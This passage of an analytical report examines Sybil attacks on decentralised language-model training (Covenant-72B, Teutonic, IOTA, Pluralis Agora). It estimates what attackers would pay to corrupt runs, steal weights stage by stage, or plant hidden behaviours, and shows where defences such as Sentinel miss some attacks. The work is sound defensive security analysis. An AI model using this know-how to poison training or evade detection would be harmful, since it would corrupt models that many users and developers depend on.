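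The arrangement is also fragile when everyone is honest. Covenant AI reports that the 72-billion-parameter model strained the validator, which sometimes ran out of memory, and that contributors then fell out of sync. The progress report says that the largest validator "or the most trustworthy one" maintains the checkpoints, which leaves open who judges trustworthiness.

Covenant-72B had no approval process of its own, but every registration had to be recorded on the Bittensor blockchain. According to CVJ.CH, the Opentensor Foundation controls the machines that add new blocks to that chain, which makes the foundation a gatekeeper.

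### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

This last dependence became the subject of a public dispute in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported on 9 April that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, had announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He accused Jacob Steeves, who co-founded the network and co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of keeping effective control of it. Three people share the authority to approve upgrades to Bittensor, and Dare claimed that Steeves dominated the other two. He also accused Steeves of cutting off the new tokens that the network pays to Covenant AI's subnets, removing the company's power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawing support for its infrastructure, and selling tokens to pressure it.

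Steeves denied this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he could not suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's three subnets because they "were not running", and that the sales affected their payments as anyone else's would. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, but did not respond to the broader claim about control over upgrades. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German report from around the same time, noted that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations.

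The exit is certain, but the reasons for it remain contested. It didn't interrupt Covenant-72B, because pre-training was over and the checkpoints were public under an open licence. Dare said the company would continue its work on decentralised training elsewhere.

Training on the subnet also continued, but without Gauntlet. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), an enthusiastic piece in Bittensor's trade press, Steeves started a replacement called Teutonic on 13 April, while Dare still held the subnet's owner key. Steeves said that he had written the original version of the old mechanism and that it "is limited and won't work". He complained that it forced everyone onto the same hardware and left little room for improvement. Gauntlet's designers had promised no control over hardware, and there was no formal control, but most people will buy the same machine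 when they are competing to finish the same task in the same 20 minutes.

Teutonic replaces whole models instead of averaging updates. Contributors download the current best model, the "king", improve it by any method they like, and submit a complete new model. Validators compare the two on the same text, and the challenger becomes king only if it is better by a set margin. The subnet's entire reward goes to the contributor who submitted the king. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description published with the resulting model, reports 2,163 comparisons between 2 June and 10 August 2026, of which challengers won 203.

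The best model has 8.6 billion parameters, although its makers market it as 10 billion. They report an average of 62.3 percent over 11 tests, compared with 57.6 percent for Covenant-72B. Nobody had independently reproduced these results, and Dendrite Holdings does not say whether the training data contained questions from the tests. Steeves had spoken in April of training a trillion-parameter model.

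Extra identities matter less in Teutonic, as in the earlier Bittensor contest with a single winner. They mainly give a participant more attempts, and luck helps little because a challenger whose true improvement only just equals the required margin should pass Teutonic's statistical threshold in about one duel in a thousand. However, a single identity is more dangerous. Covenant-72B averaged each contributor's work with that of about sixteen others, which diluted any planted behaviour. A Teutonic challenger needs only one key to win with an otherwise better model that hides such a behaviour, and everyone else then trains from that model.

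## Open entry when each contributor holds part of the model

Contributors to Covenant-72B needed eight B200 chips largely because each trained the whole model. An organiser can admit much smaller machines by splitting the model. In pipeline-parallel training, the organiser divides the layers into consecutive blocks, called stages, and each contributor runs only one. A contributor in the first stage processes a batch of text and sends the results, called activations, to a contributor in the second stage, and so on until the last stage calculates the error. Gradients then travel back through the same machines. Several contributors usually run copies, or replicas, of the same stage on different batches and average their weights from time to time, so bad updates remain a problem within every stage.

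### How one bad machine spreads errors

In a data-parallel run, an attacker with a tenth of the machines supplies a tenth of the updates. The same share can affect far more of the work in a pipeline, because each machine's output is the next machine's input. If the attacker holds a tenth of the machines at every stage and each batch takes a random path, 52 percent of batches pass through at least one of the attacker's machines in a run with seven stages, and 97 percent in a run with 32.

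Taking a median of the activations doesn't protect against corrupted ones, because the machines in a stage work on different batches and should produce different results. Repeating every calculation would halve the speed of the run. The corruption can also look harmless at first and grow from stage to stage, so a check may flag an honest machine at a later stage.

An attacker also needs fewer identities to gain a majority. If each of 32 stages has eight honest machines, the attacker needs 256 identities to match the number of honest machines in the whole run but only eight to match the number in one stage, and every batch passes through that stage. All eight have to end up in the same stage, so how the run assigns newcomers to stages matters as much as how it admits them.

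### Collecting the whole model

An attacker can no longer copy the whole model with a single identity, but can collect its stages one at a time by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new identity. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) calls this a piecewise Sybil attack.

Suppose the run puts each new identity in one of $S$ stages at random. When $k$ stages are still missing, the next identity brings one of them with probability $k/S$, so finding one takes $S/k$ identities on average. Collecting all the stages therefore takes

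$$\frac{S}{S}+\frac{S}{S-1}+\dots+\frac{S}{1} = S\,H_S ,$$

where $H_S$ is the harmonic number $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1S$. With 32 stages, this comes to about 130 identities. The first 28 stages take 63 of them and the last four take the other 67, so an impatient thief might stop at 28 and train the missing layers alone.

The thief doesn't need 130 machines, because one machine can use the identities in turn. The weights change while it does this, but they change less towards the end of training, so parts collected then should fit together better.

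Keeping each machine in one stage until it leaves doesn't prevent this theft, because the thief leaves and rejoins anyway. Tying each contributor to one stage permanently would prevent it, but the run would have to recognise a contributor who returns under a new key, which is the original Sybil problem.

Sending newcomers to the stage with the fewest machines can hinder a thief with one machine, but it helps a thief with 32. In a quiet run, the single machine creates a shortage when it leaves, so the rule sends it straight back to the same stage. A thief with 32 machines can keep each one in place so that the rule sends the next one elsewhere, and therefore needs about 32 identities instead of 130.

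Replicas don't change the average of 130, because a newcomer still has a 1 in 32 chance of landing in any particular stage. They do provide more places, so openings come up more often. Long and colleagues consider a run that redraws all its places $T$ times, with $R$ replicas of each stage and a thief who owns a share $p$ of the machines. The chance of having held every stage is

$$\left[1-(1-p)^{RT}\right]^S .$$

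If a thief controls 1 percent of the machines and each of the model's 32 stages has ten replicas, the thief's chance of collecting every stage is below one in a million after ten draws but 81 percent after 50. A run may therefore become unsafe if it continues long enough.

### IOTA

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline-parallel system that the company Macrocosmos designed to replace an earlier contest between complete models on Bittensor's Subnet 9. According to Quinque and colleagues, the contest needed replacing because every contributor had to fit a whole model on its own machine and because paying only the winner encouraged people to hoard models. They want IOTA to accept hardware ranging from consumer graphics cards to the newest chips.

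A contributor can register at any time, subject to Bittensor's fee and limit on places. The orchestrator, a central coordinator, assigns the contributor a layer. The contributor then waits for the next full synchronisation, copies the weights from others working on that layer and starts work.

Validators secretly choose a contributor and repeat part of its training to check its work. Because the validator starts from the same inputs, it shouldn't blame the contributor for errors from an earlier stage. The results have to match closely, so contributors can't experiment with better methods as they can under Gauntlet. A validator also needs roughly as much computing power as the contributor it checks. If validators can check only a tenth of the contributors at once, a saboteur with one key has a 90 percent chance of going unchecked in each period.

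IOTA pays a fixed amount for each backward pass, the step in which a contributor calculates gradients. This is the proportional rule ($c = 1$), so dividing one card among several keys earns no extra pay. Quinque and colleagues also designed a method called CLASP, which would compare different paths through the pipeline to estimate how much each contributor improves the model. They left it out of the first release.

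Stealing the model hardly matters in IOTA. The system puts all the data it produces in a globally accessible database, so secrecy doesn't appear to be a design goal.

### Pluralis's open runs

Pluralis wants to keep its models from leaking. Its *A Third Path Protocol Learning* argues for permissionless participation, sustainable incentives and guaranteed access to the most capable models. Long and colleagues, who work at the company, explain that contributors can recover the cost of training only if the network can charge for using the model, which it can't do if any participant can take a copy.

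The company's first public run, Node0-7.5B, was in September 2025. According to *node0*, the description of its software, anyone with a 16-gigabyte consumer graphics card could join. Pluralis counts more than 1,700 cards in that run. Pluralis-8B followed in 2026 with 330 contributor nodes and a new system called Agora.

Agora requires more, according to Pluralis' *Requirements*: a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory per card, and a stable connection of 200 megabits per second. The round trip to the existing machines in North America must also take less than 80 milliseconds. Pluralis' *Quick Start* says machines elsewhere routinely miss this limit. That excludes most of the world's home users, but an attacker abroad can rent a machine in an American data centre.

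Each contributor needs a Hugging Face account. Accounts are free and can each have at most two machines active at once, so someone who opens nine can run 18 machines.

According to Pluralis' *Running Agora*, the software then tests the connection, downloads model weights and joins the queue for authorisation. Once admitted, a machine spends 50 steps matching its weights to those of its peers. For another 20 steps it processes batches, but its weights don't yet count in the average. The whole process takes several hours. Its purpose is to bring the machine up to date, although it resembles probation.

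Contributors earn points for computation and for being present. Points for computation are proportional to the work done, but each machine also earns points for presence, which favours extra identities. The limit of two machines per account reduces this advantage only to the extent that people stick to one account.

Avraham and colleagues write that the Authorizer, which controls entry, sends newcomers to stages short of resources. They say it limits how quickly newcomers can join because machines with outdated weights disturb training and averaging fails more often when too many arrive at once. The limit should also slow down anyone trying to collect all the parts of the model. To prevent malicious behaviour, the Authorizer verifies the contributor's software package, though someone who controls the machine might be able to present one program and run another.

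Pluralis-8B had only seven stages, so with random placement a thief would have needed about 18 identities on average to collect them all. If each entry took six hours, a single card could have done this in four and a half days of the 40-day run, plus any time in the queue. Placement by need might have returned the card to stages the thief already had, but with about 15 departures a day, the shortages would have moved from stage to stage.

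Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights. This seems to apply only to outside contributors, because services that Pluralis hosts save checkpoints of the run. Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. At one moment during the run, its live dashboard showed 61 nodes online, with Pluralis providing 92 percent of the computing power and outside contributors 8 percent, though the split may have been different at other times.

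### Watching the traffic between stages

IOTA's validators repeat some of the work. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Sentinel*, propose a cheaper check, which looks for messages that differ from what a stage normally sends:

1. A trusted verifier between two stages keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through.
2. It compares each new message with this average, using four measures of distance.
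3. It flags messages outside the range it has learned from honest machines. The range adjusts during training to keep false alarms rare.
4. It warns the verifiers further along, so that they don't blame their own machines for the corrupted batch.
5. It bans a machine after five flagged messages, or immediately if one is extremely far off. A hundred clean steps in a row cancel one earlier violation.

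Most of the tests trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages of eight. Others used between 64 and 256 workers, and the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was trained on 176. Dolatabadi and colleagues made 25 or 37.5 percent of the workers in each attacked stage malicious. The attackers sent zeros, random numbers, old messages or messages with added noise, or they changed the signs or size of the numbers they sent. The tests covered more than 75 combinations.

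Without a defence, the model's final loss rose from 3.82 to 11.76 when malicious workers sent zeros as activations. With Sentinel, it was 3.81. But Sentinel caught none of the workers that reversed their gradients or randomly flipped the signs of some of them, and the loss in those tests was between 3.89 and 3.99. In the test with a 4-billion-parameter model, it missed almost a third of the attackers, though the loss was only 0.05 higher than in a run without attacks. In one test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, five of every eight workers that Sentinel identified as malicious were honest.

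These results support the claim that the attacks Sentinel misses tend to do less harm, at least when the attacker aims to spoil the run. Dolatabadi and colleagues don't claim that Sentinel detects hidden behaviours planted in the model.

### What Sentinel needs from admission

Sentinel assumes that the verifiers are honest, that trusted machines run the first and last layers, and that only honest workers take part in a warm-up period, which lasted 1,000 steps in the tests. It also assumes that fewer than half of the workers in each stage are malicious. A run can meet the warm-up condition by admitting strangers only afterward, but Sentinel can't itself enforce the limit on malicious workers.

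Placing attackers at random doesn't ensure an honest majority in every stage. In the tests with 25 percent malicious workers, exactly two of the eight in each attacked stage were malicious. If 32 malicious workers out of 128 had landed at random across 16 stages, there would have been more than an 80 percent chance of at least one stage where they made up half or more. For $S$ stages of $d$ workers, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the total number of malicious workers is at most

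$$S\left(\frac d2-\sqrt{\frac d2\,\ln\frac S\epsilon}\right).$$

For 16 stages of eight workers and a probability of 95 percent, this number is negative, so the proof guarantees nothing at that size. With 100 workers per stage, the proof holds even if about a third of workers are malicious. Small stages are therefore hard to protect by random placement, and Agora instead places newcomers where they are needed.

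Collusion is the other weak point. In most of the tests, only a quarter of the malicious workers acted at once. Sentinel still worked when up to 60 percent of them coordinated, but beyond that it accused many more honest workers. A Sybil attacker owns all its keys and can easily coordinate them all. In a further test, all the attackers started at the same moment, but each used a randomly chosen method, which a single owner probably wouldn't do.

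Sentinel checks only the messages between stages. Replicas of a stage can still send bad weights or gradients during averaging, so each stage also needs a robust aggregation rule. Krum, for example, tolerates at most two attackers in a stage of eight replicas. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined Sentinel with Krum without harming training, but the attackers in that test did not tamper with the averaging.

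Sentinel runs its verifiers on the trainers, the machines that pass batches between stages, and Pluralis operated all of the trainers in Pluralis-8B. But according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the company's September 2026 run, Pluralis-13B, let contributors' machines pass batches directly to one another. A run without central trainers would need another trusted place for the verifiers. Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers could take on this role only with proper authentication, so letting contributors do the checking would require stricter admission.

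### Making stolen parts incompatible

Long and colleagues try to stop thieves from combining parts collected at different times. Suppose that the first stage ends by multiplying its result by 2 and the second begins by multiplying it by 3, so that together they multiply by 6. The run can pick a random number, multiply the first weight by it and divide the second by it:

| Period | Random number | First stage | Second stage | Together |
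|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |

The model works the same way in every period, but a thief who combines the first stage from period 1 with the second stage from period 3 gets 3 instead of 6. The real method uses large random invertible matrices in place of the random numbers, and the machines delete them after use. Someone present in two neighbouring periods could still match the parts, so newcomers must wait two periods before they start.

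In tests on two public models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 such changes barely affected prediction accuracy. A model assembled from mismatched parts performed no better than an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train from scratch, though a better retraining method might need less. Training with the changes also worked on small models, but it requires a compatible optimiser, which rules out the widely used Adam. All these tests were simulations on a single machine, without real network delays or contributors coming and going.

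The defence assumes that most participants are honest, that every participant proves it has at least one machine able to run a stage, and that a thief has few machines compared with the run. It stops a thief from using one card under 130 names in turn, because the thief must now hold all the stages at nearly the same time, which takes many cards. This is the simultaneous test of resources that Douceur called for, but it works only if admission ensures that every identity has its own card.

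An honest majority isn't enough to prevent theft of the model either. If a run has 32 stages with ten honest machines each, a thief who adds 130 machines owns only 29 percent of the total but has a better than even chance of holding every stage at once. In a run with seven stages, like Pluralis-8B, a thief would need 18 consumer cards on average to hold every stage.

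## What a large share of the identities would cost an attacker

At the lowest advertised prices of September 2026, the 18 consumer cards that could on average collect a seven-stage model would rent for about $26 a day. Holding half the places in a run like Covenant-72B would cost hundreds of times as much. An attacker's bill has five parts:

- Creating keys or accounts. Keys cost practically nothing, but accounts take time or money.
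- Registration fees.
- Capital tied up in stakes.
- Hardware, for as long as the identities have to work.
- Losing identities. If the run expels a key, the attacker loses its stake and has to register a replacement and build up its record.

For $k$ identities over $T$ days, the total is

$$C = k\,(A + F + iST + hT) + \ell\,(A + F + S + B) - W ,$$

where $A$ is the price of an account or key, $F$ the fee, $S$ the stake, $i$ the daily interest rate and $h$ the daily cost of the hardware behind one identity. The attacker loses $\ell$ identities, spends $B$ on building up each replacement, and receives rewards $W$ while it behaves well.

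### Prices in 2026

In September 2026, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed two consumer cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX 4090, from $0.039 and $0.060 an hour. An attacker probably couldn't rent fifty cards at those prices. The same list had an H100 at $0.158, which is unusually low. The estimates below therefore assume that a consumer card costs $0.06 to $0.60 an hour.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of an H100 at $2.74 per chip-hour in an index of actual transactions and at a median of $3.53 in advertisements. B200s cost $9.52 per chip-hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so a machine with eight of them would cost $1,828 a day. GPUTable's cheapest B200 offer in September was $3.06.

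The attacker's cost depends heavily on when it rents the GPUs. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that B200 rental prices had risen 120 percent since January 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article based on data from the same company, puts the rise at 111 percent by late October and says prices had fallen about 23 percent below their January level in the first quarter. If the November price is comparable with these figures, renting a B200 cost roughly $4.40 an hour in January.

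Bittensor's fees are harder to estimate because each subnet has its own. *Bittensor's Subnet Registration Costs Soar to $470,000* (Miller, 2026) values 1,500 TAO, the price of creating a whole subnet, at around $470,000 in June, or about $313 per TAO. At that rate, Bittensor's default minimum and maximum fees for registering one key, 0.0005 and 100 TAO, are 16 cents and $31,300. A 2025 copy of taostats' *Subnet Weights Placed By Validators For Each Miner* shows a fee of 0.30 TAO, or $94 at the same rate, on a subnet with all 256 places taken. That subnet wasn't a training run, but its fee is a useful example between the two limits.

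Interest on a stake is a minor expense. At 10 percent a year, a $10,000 stake costs $2.74 a day in interest, as much as renting one H100 for an hour.

Replacing a trusted identity can cost more than registering one. In the earlier probation example, a newcomer needed 67 machine-hours to earn trust. Those hours would cost about $1,500 on an eight-H100 machine at October's transaction price, but could cost as little as $4 on a single consumer card.

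### A third of a run with free keys

If keys are free to create and a run has 100 honest contributors with one key each, an attacker needs 50 keys to hold a third of all the keys. The attacker's cost depends on what the run requires each key to do.

| Requirement for each key | Hardware for 50 keys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote or hold a place, without training | An ordinary computer | Almost nothing |
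| Pass a one-hour speed test at any time | One consumer card for 50 hours | $3 to $30 |
| Work continuously | 50 consumer cards | $72 to $720 a day |

Continuous work over a 40-day run would cost between about $2,900 and $29,000. The speed test costs little to pass because one card can take it under every key in turn. The tenfold range in the last row comes entirely from the assumed rental price.

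If the run also required one account for every two machines, as Pluralis does, the attacker would need 25 accounts. Each account would have to cost about $115 to double the cost of the cheapest 40-day attack.

### Eight of fifteen places

The 1.2-billion-parameter run averaged the updates of its top 15 contributors and kept only the sign of each value in the result. An attacker who owned eight of the 15 selected keys could therefore decide the direction of the change to any weight for which all 15 updates were the same size.

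One H100 was enough to do the work, but an attacker also had to outscore other contributors. Galaxy Research, part of the cryptocurrency company Galaxy, reports that nearly 200 GPUs took part. If several contributors combined their GPUs, the attacker would have needed more than one H100 per key. The table gives the range of costs at October 2026 prices, from the transaction index price to the median advertised price.

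| H100s behind each of eight keys | Cost per day | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $530–$680 | $16,000–$20,000 |
| 4 | $2,100–$2,700 | $63,000–$81,000 |
| 8 | $4,200–$5,400 | $126,000–$163,000 |

At a starting fee of 0.30 TAO, registering the eight keys slowly would add about $750, and registering them all at once would add about $1,900. Slow registration would cost little more than a dollar in total at the default minimum fee and $250,000 at the ceiling, which is more than a month of hardware costs in any row of the table.

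Registering is thus usually much cheaper than being selected. The attacker also has to run its machines while its ratings rise. If 40 keys submit updates and the validators test five per round, they test each key once every eight rounds on average, so a new key can't earn a high rating immediately.

### Half of a run with twenty large machines

Covenant-72B had up to 20 places per round, and contributors filled about 17 on average. To take ten of the 20, an attacker could put three keys in the empty places, but the other seven would have to displace honest contributors.

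Ten machines would be enough if they consistently outscored at least seven of the honest ones. If all machines were equally good, ten attacking keys competing with 17 honest ones would win 7.4 places on average, so the attacker would need 17 keys to expect ten places. The table assumes eight B200s behind each key and a run of 91 days, the length of Covenant-72B without interruptions.

| Price per B200-hour | Ten machines | 17 machines |
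|---|---|---|
| $3.06 (cheapest offer, September 2026) | $5,900 a day, $535,000 in all | $10,000 a day, $909,000 in all |
| $4.40 (estimate for January 2026) | $8,400 a day, $769,000 in all | $14,400 a day, $1.3 million in all |
| $9.52 (28 November 2026) | $18,300 a day, $1.7 million in all | $31,100 a day, $2.8 million in all |

The January price is the best guide to the cost of attacking the actual run, which began in September 2025. The fees would hardly have mattered, because ten slow registrations at 0.30 TAO each cost about $940.

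An attacker may not need to hold its places for the whole run. The final phase of Covenant-72B, which used higher-quality data, took 90 rounds, or about 32 hours. Ten machines for that period would cost around $24,000 at November prices, plus whatever the attacker spent beforehand to get its keys selected.

### Rewards as a subsidy

These figures leave out what the run pays the attacker. According to Galaxy Research, Bittensor issues up to one of a subnet's own tokens every 12 seconds to reward participants, and 41 percent goes to contributors, or at most 2,952 tokens a day. The TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that the subnet destroyed half of the contributors' rewards during the Covenant-72B run. The remaining half was worth about $11,000 a day in mid-December 2025, when the token traded at around $7.50.

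An attacker earning half of these rewards would have received about $5,500 a day, or two thirds of the $8,400 daily rent for ten machines at January prices. Its net cost would have been $2,900 a day, or about $265,000 over 91 days. With 17 machines, its net cost would have been about $8,800 a day.

Selling the tokens might have been difficult, because only about $48,000 worth were traded each day. The attacker's sales would have made up more than a tenth of that and probably lowered the price. The attacker could have kept the tokens instead, but a successful attack would have made them worth less.

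The subsidy can also exceed the cost. In the efficiency contest that followed the run, the subnet paid out only about 5 percent of the contributors' rewards, all to the winner. The TAO Daily puts that at roughly $5,000 a day, which implies that the full rewards were worth about $100,000 a day at the time. If the training run had paid half of that, an attacker with half the rewards would have earned $25,000 a day, more than the $18,300 rent for ten machines even at November's prices.

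Such profits would attract other contributors, who would bid up the registration fee and make it harder to be selected. But a run has to pay enough to keep honest contributors' machines working, and the same payments can sustain an attacker with similar costs. In December, the rewards wouldn't have covered the rent for 20 machines, so honest contributors probably had cheaper hardware or expected the token to rise. An attacker in the same position would have paid little or nothing for its places.

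INTELLECT-2 offered no such subsidy because its contributors donated their computing power. A run that pays contributors can reduce the subsidy by withholding rewards until the end, though this is hard on honest contributors with monthly bills.

### Who a hardware floor keeps out

A minimum hardware requirement raises the price of an identity, but it also reduces the number of honest contributors. If $n$ honest contributors meet the requirement and the required machine costs $h$ a day, an attacker must spend $nh$ a day to match their number. Raising the requirement makes an attack more expensive only if $h$ grows by a larger factor than $n$ shrinks.

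Suppose 110 honest people want to contribute and every identity counts equally. A hundred have one RTX 4090 each, five have machines with eight H100s and five have machines with eight B200s. The table uses the cheapest RTX 4090 offer, October's transaction price for H100s and November's for B200s.

| Minimum hardware | Honest contributors left | Attacker's daily cost to match them |
|---|---|---|
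| One RTX 4090 | 110 | $158 |
| Eight H100s | 10 | $5,260 |
| Eight B200s | 5 | $9,140 |

Requiring eight H100s makes the attack 33 times as expensive but excludes 91 percent of the honest contributors. Requiring eight B200s instead more than triples the price of an identity, but the attack becomes only about 74 percent more expensive because half of the remaining contributors drop out. If only two contributors had B200 machines, the attack would cost $3,660 a day, less than under the H100 requirement.

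An attacker also needs the machines only until it has done its damage, while an honest contributor needs them for the whole run. Renting eight GPUs for a 91-day run would cost $166,000 at November prices. Buying them would cost at least $240,000, since Galaxy Research puts the price of a B200 or H100 at upwards of $30,000.

### Rented, idle and stolen machines

The estimates assume that the attacker rents everything. Renting requires no prior investment, but rental companies have records of their customers, and someone who wants 80 B200s at once may have to wait or pay more.

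A company with idle chips pays mainly for electricity. At an assumed 15 kilowatts per eight-B200 machine and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, ten machines would cost $360 a day, one fiftieth of the daily rent in November. This saves money only if the company couldn't have rented out the chips. At the high prices of late 2026, it would usually have found a customer.

Owners of large data centres could easily overwhelm today's runs. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that Covenant AI's network was the largest active one, with about a three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading AI data centre.

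An attacker who compromises approved contributors doesn't have to rent machines or pass admission checks. To make up half of a run, the attacker needs only half as many stolen keys as new ones, and a stolen key may also come with a machine and a good record. The attack could take one deceptive email to a careless hobbyist or months of work against a data-centre company, so an average would mean little. If one company supplies half of the machines, breaking into that company might be enough.

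On Bittensor, an attacker could also try to become the validator that chooses the contributors. Validators need 20,000 TAO for competitive returns, which was worth $6.3 million at the June rate. At 10 percent interest, holding that much would cost about $1,700 a day, less than the rent for one machine with eight B200s. The attacker might need far more TAO to overtake the largest validator, but it could also persuade others to lend it their stake. It would lose heavily on its own tokens if they fell in value.

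### Has anyone done it?

Lidin and colleagues name duplicate registration as a threat to Gauntlet but don't report any attempts. For Covenant-72B, they mention suspected copying but don't say whether the copies came from owners with several keys or from contributors stealing one another's work.

Galaxy Research writes that Bittensor subnets often suffer from "cat-and-mouse games" between participants who exploit the rules and owners who try to stop them, but it gives no example of one party using many identities. The Christmas Day attack on the Gauntlet subnet required only oversized updates, and the account of it doesn't include the number of keys involved.

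The best evidence of large-scale identity farming still comes from Idena, which didn't train models. Few cases are known from training runs, but that doesn't show Sybil attacks are rare there, because an owner who pays every fee and does good work under ten keys gives the organiser no reason to investigate.

### Changing the model without being noticed

The costs of registering and being selected can be calculated from prices and published rules, but there is no comparable basis for estimating the cost of secretly changing a model's behaviour, because even the number of identities needed is unknown. An attacker who plants a narrow behaviour might need only one selected key, at $1,828 a day, or might need half the places for weeks.

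The experiments described earlier don't settle this, because Blagoev and colleagues' attackers submitted answers rather than pseudo-gradients, and none of them had to keep a high rating in Gauntlet while altering a 72-billion-parameter model. Later training may also weaken a planted behaviour, so an attacker may have to keep reinforcing it until the run ends.

An attacker can use public software, data and checkpoints to rehearse the attack on its own machines. It could learn whether a planted behaviour survives further training and how much it affects results on the published scoring tests, but not which private tests the organiser will run on the finished model.

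If each attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $s$, the expected cost per success is $C/s$. If $C$ is $1.7 million, the expected cost is $3.4 million at a 50 percent chance of success and $170 million at a 1 percent chance. The published experiments give no good reason to prefer one of those probabilities to the other.
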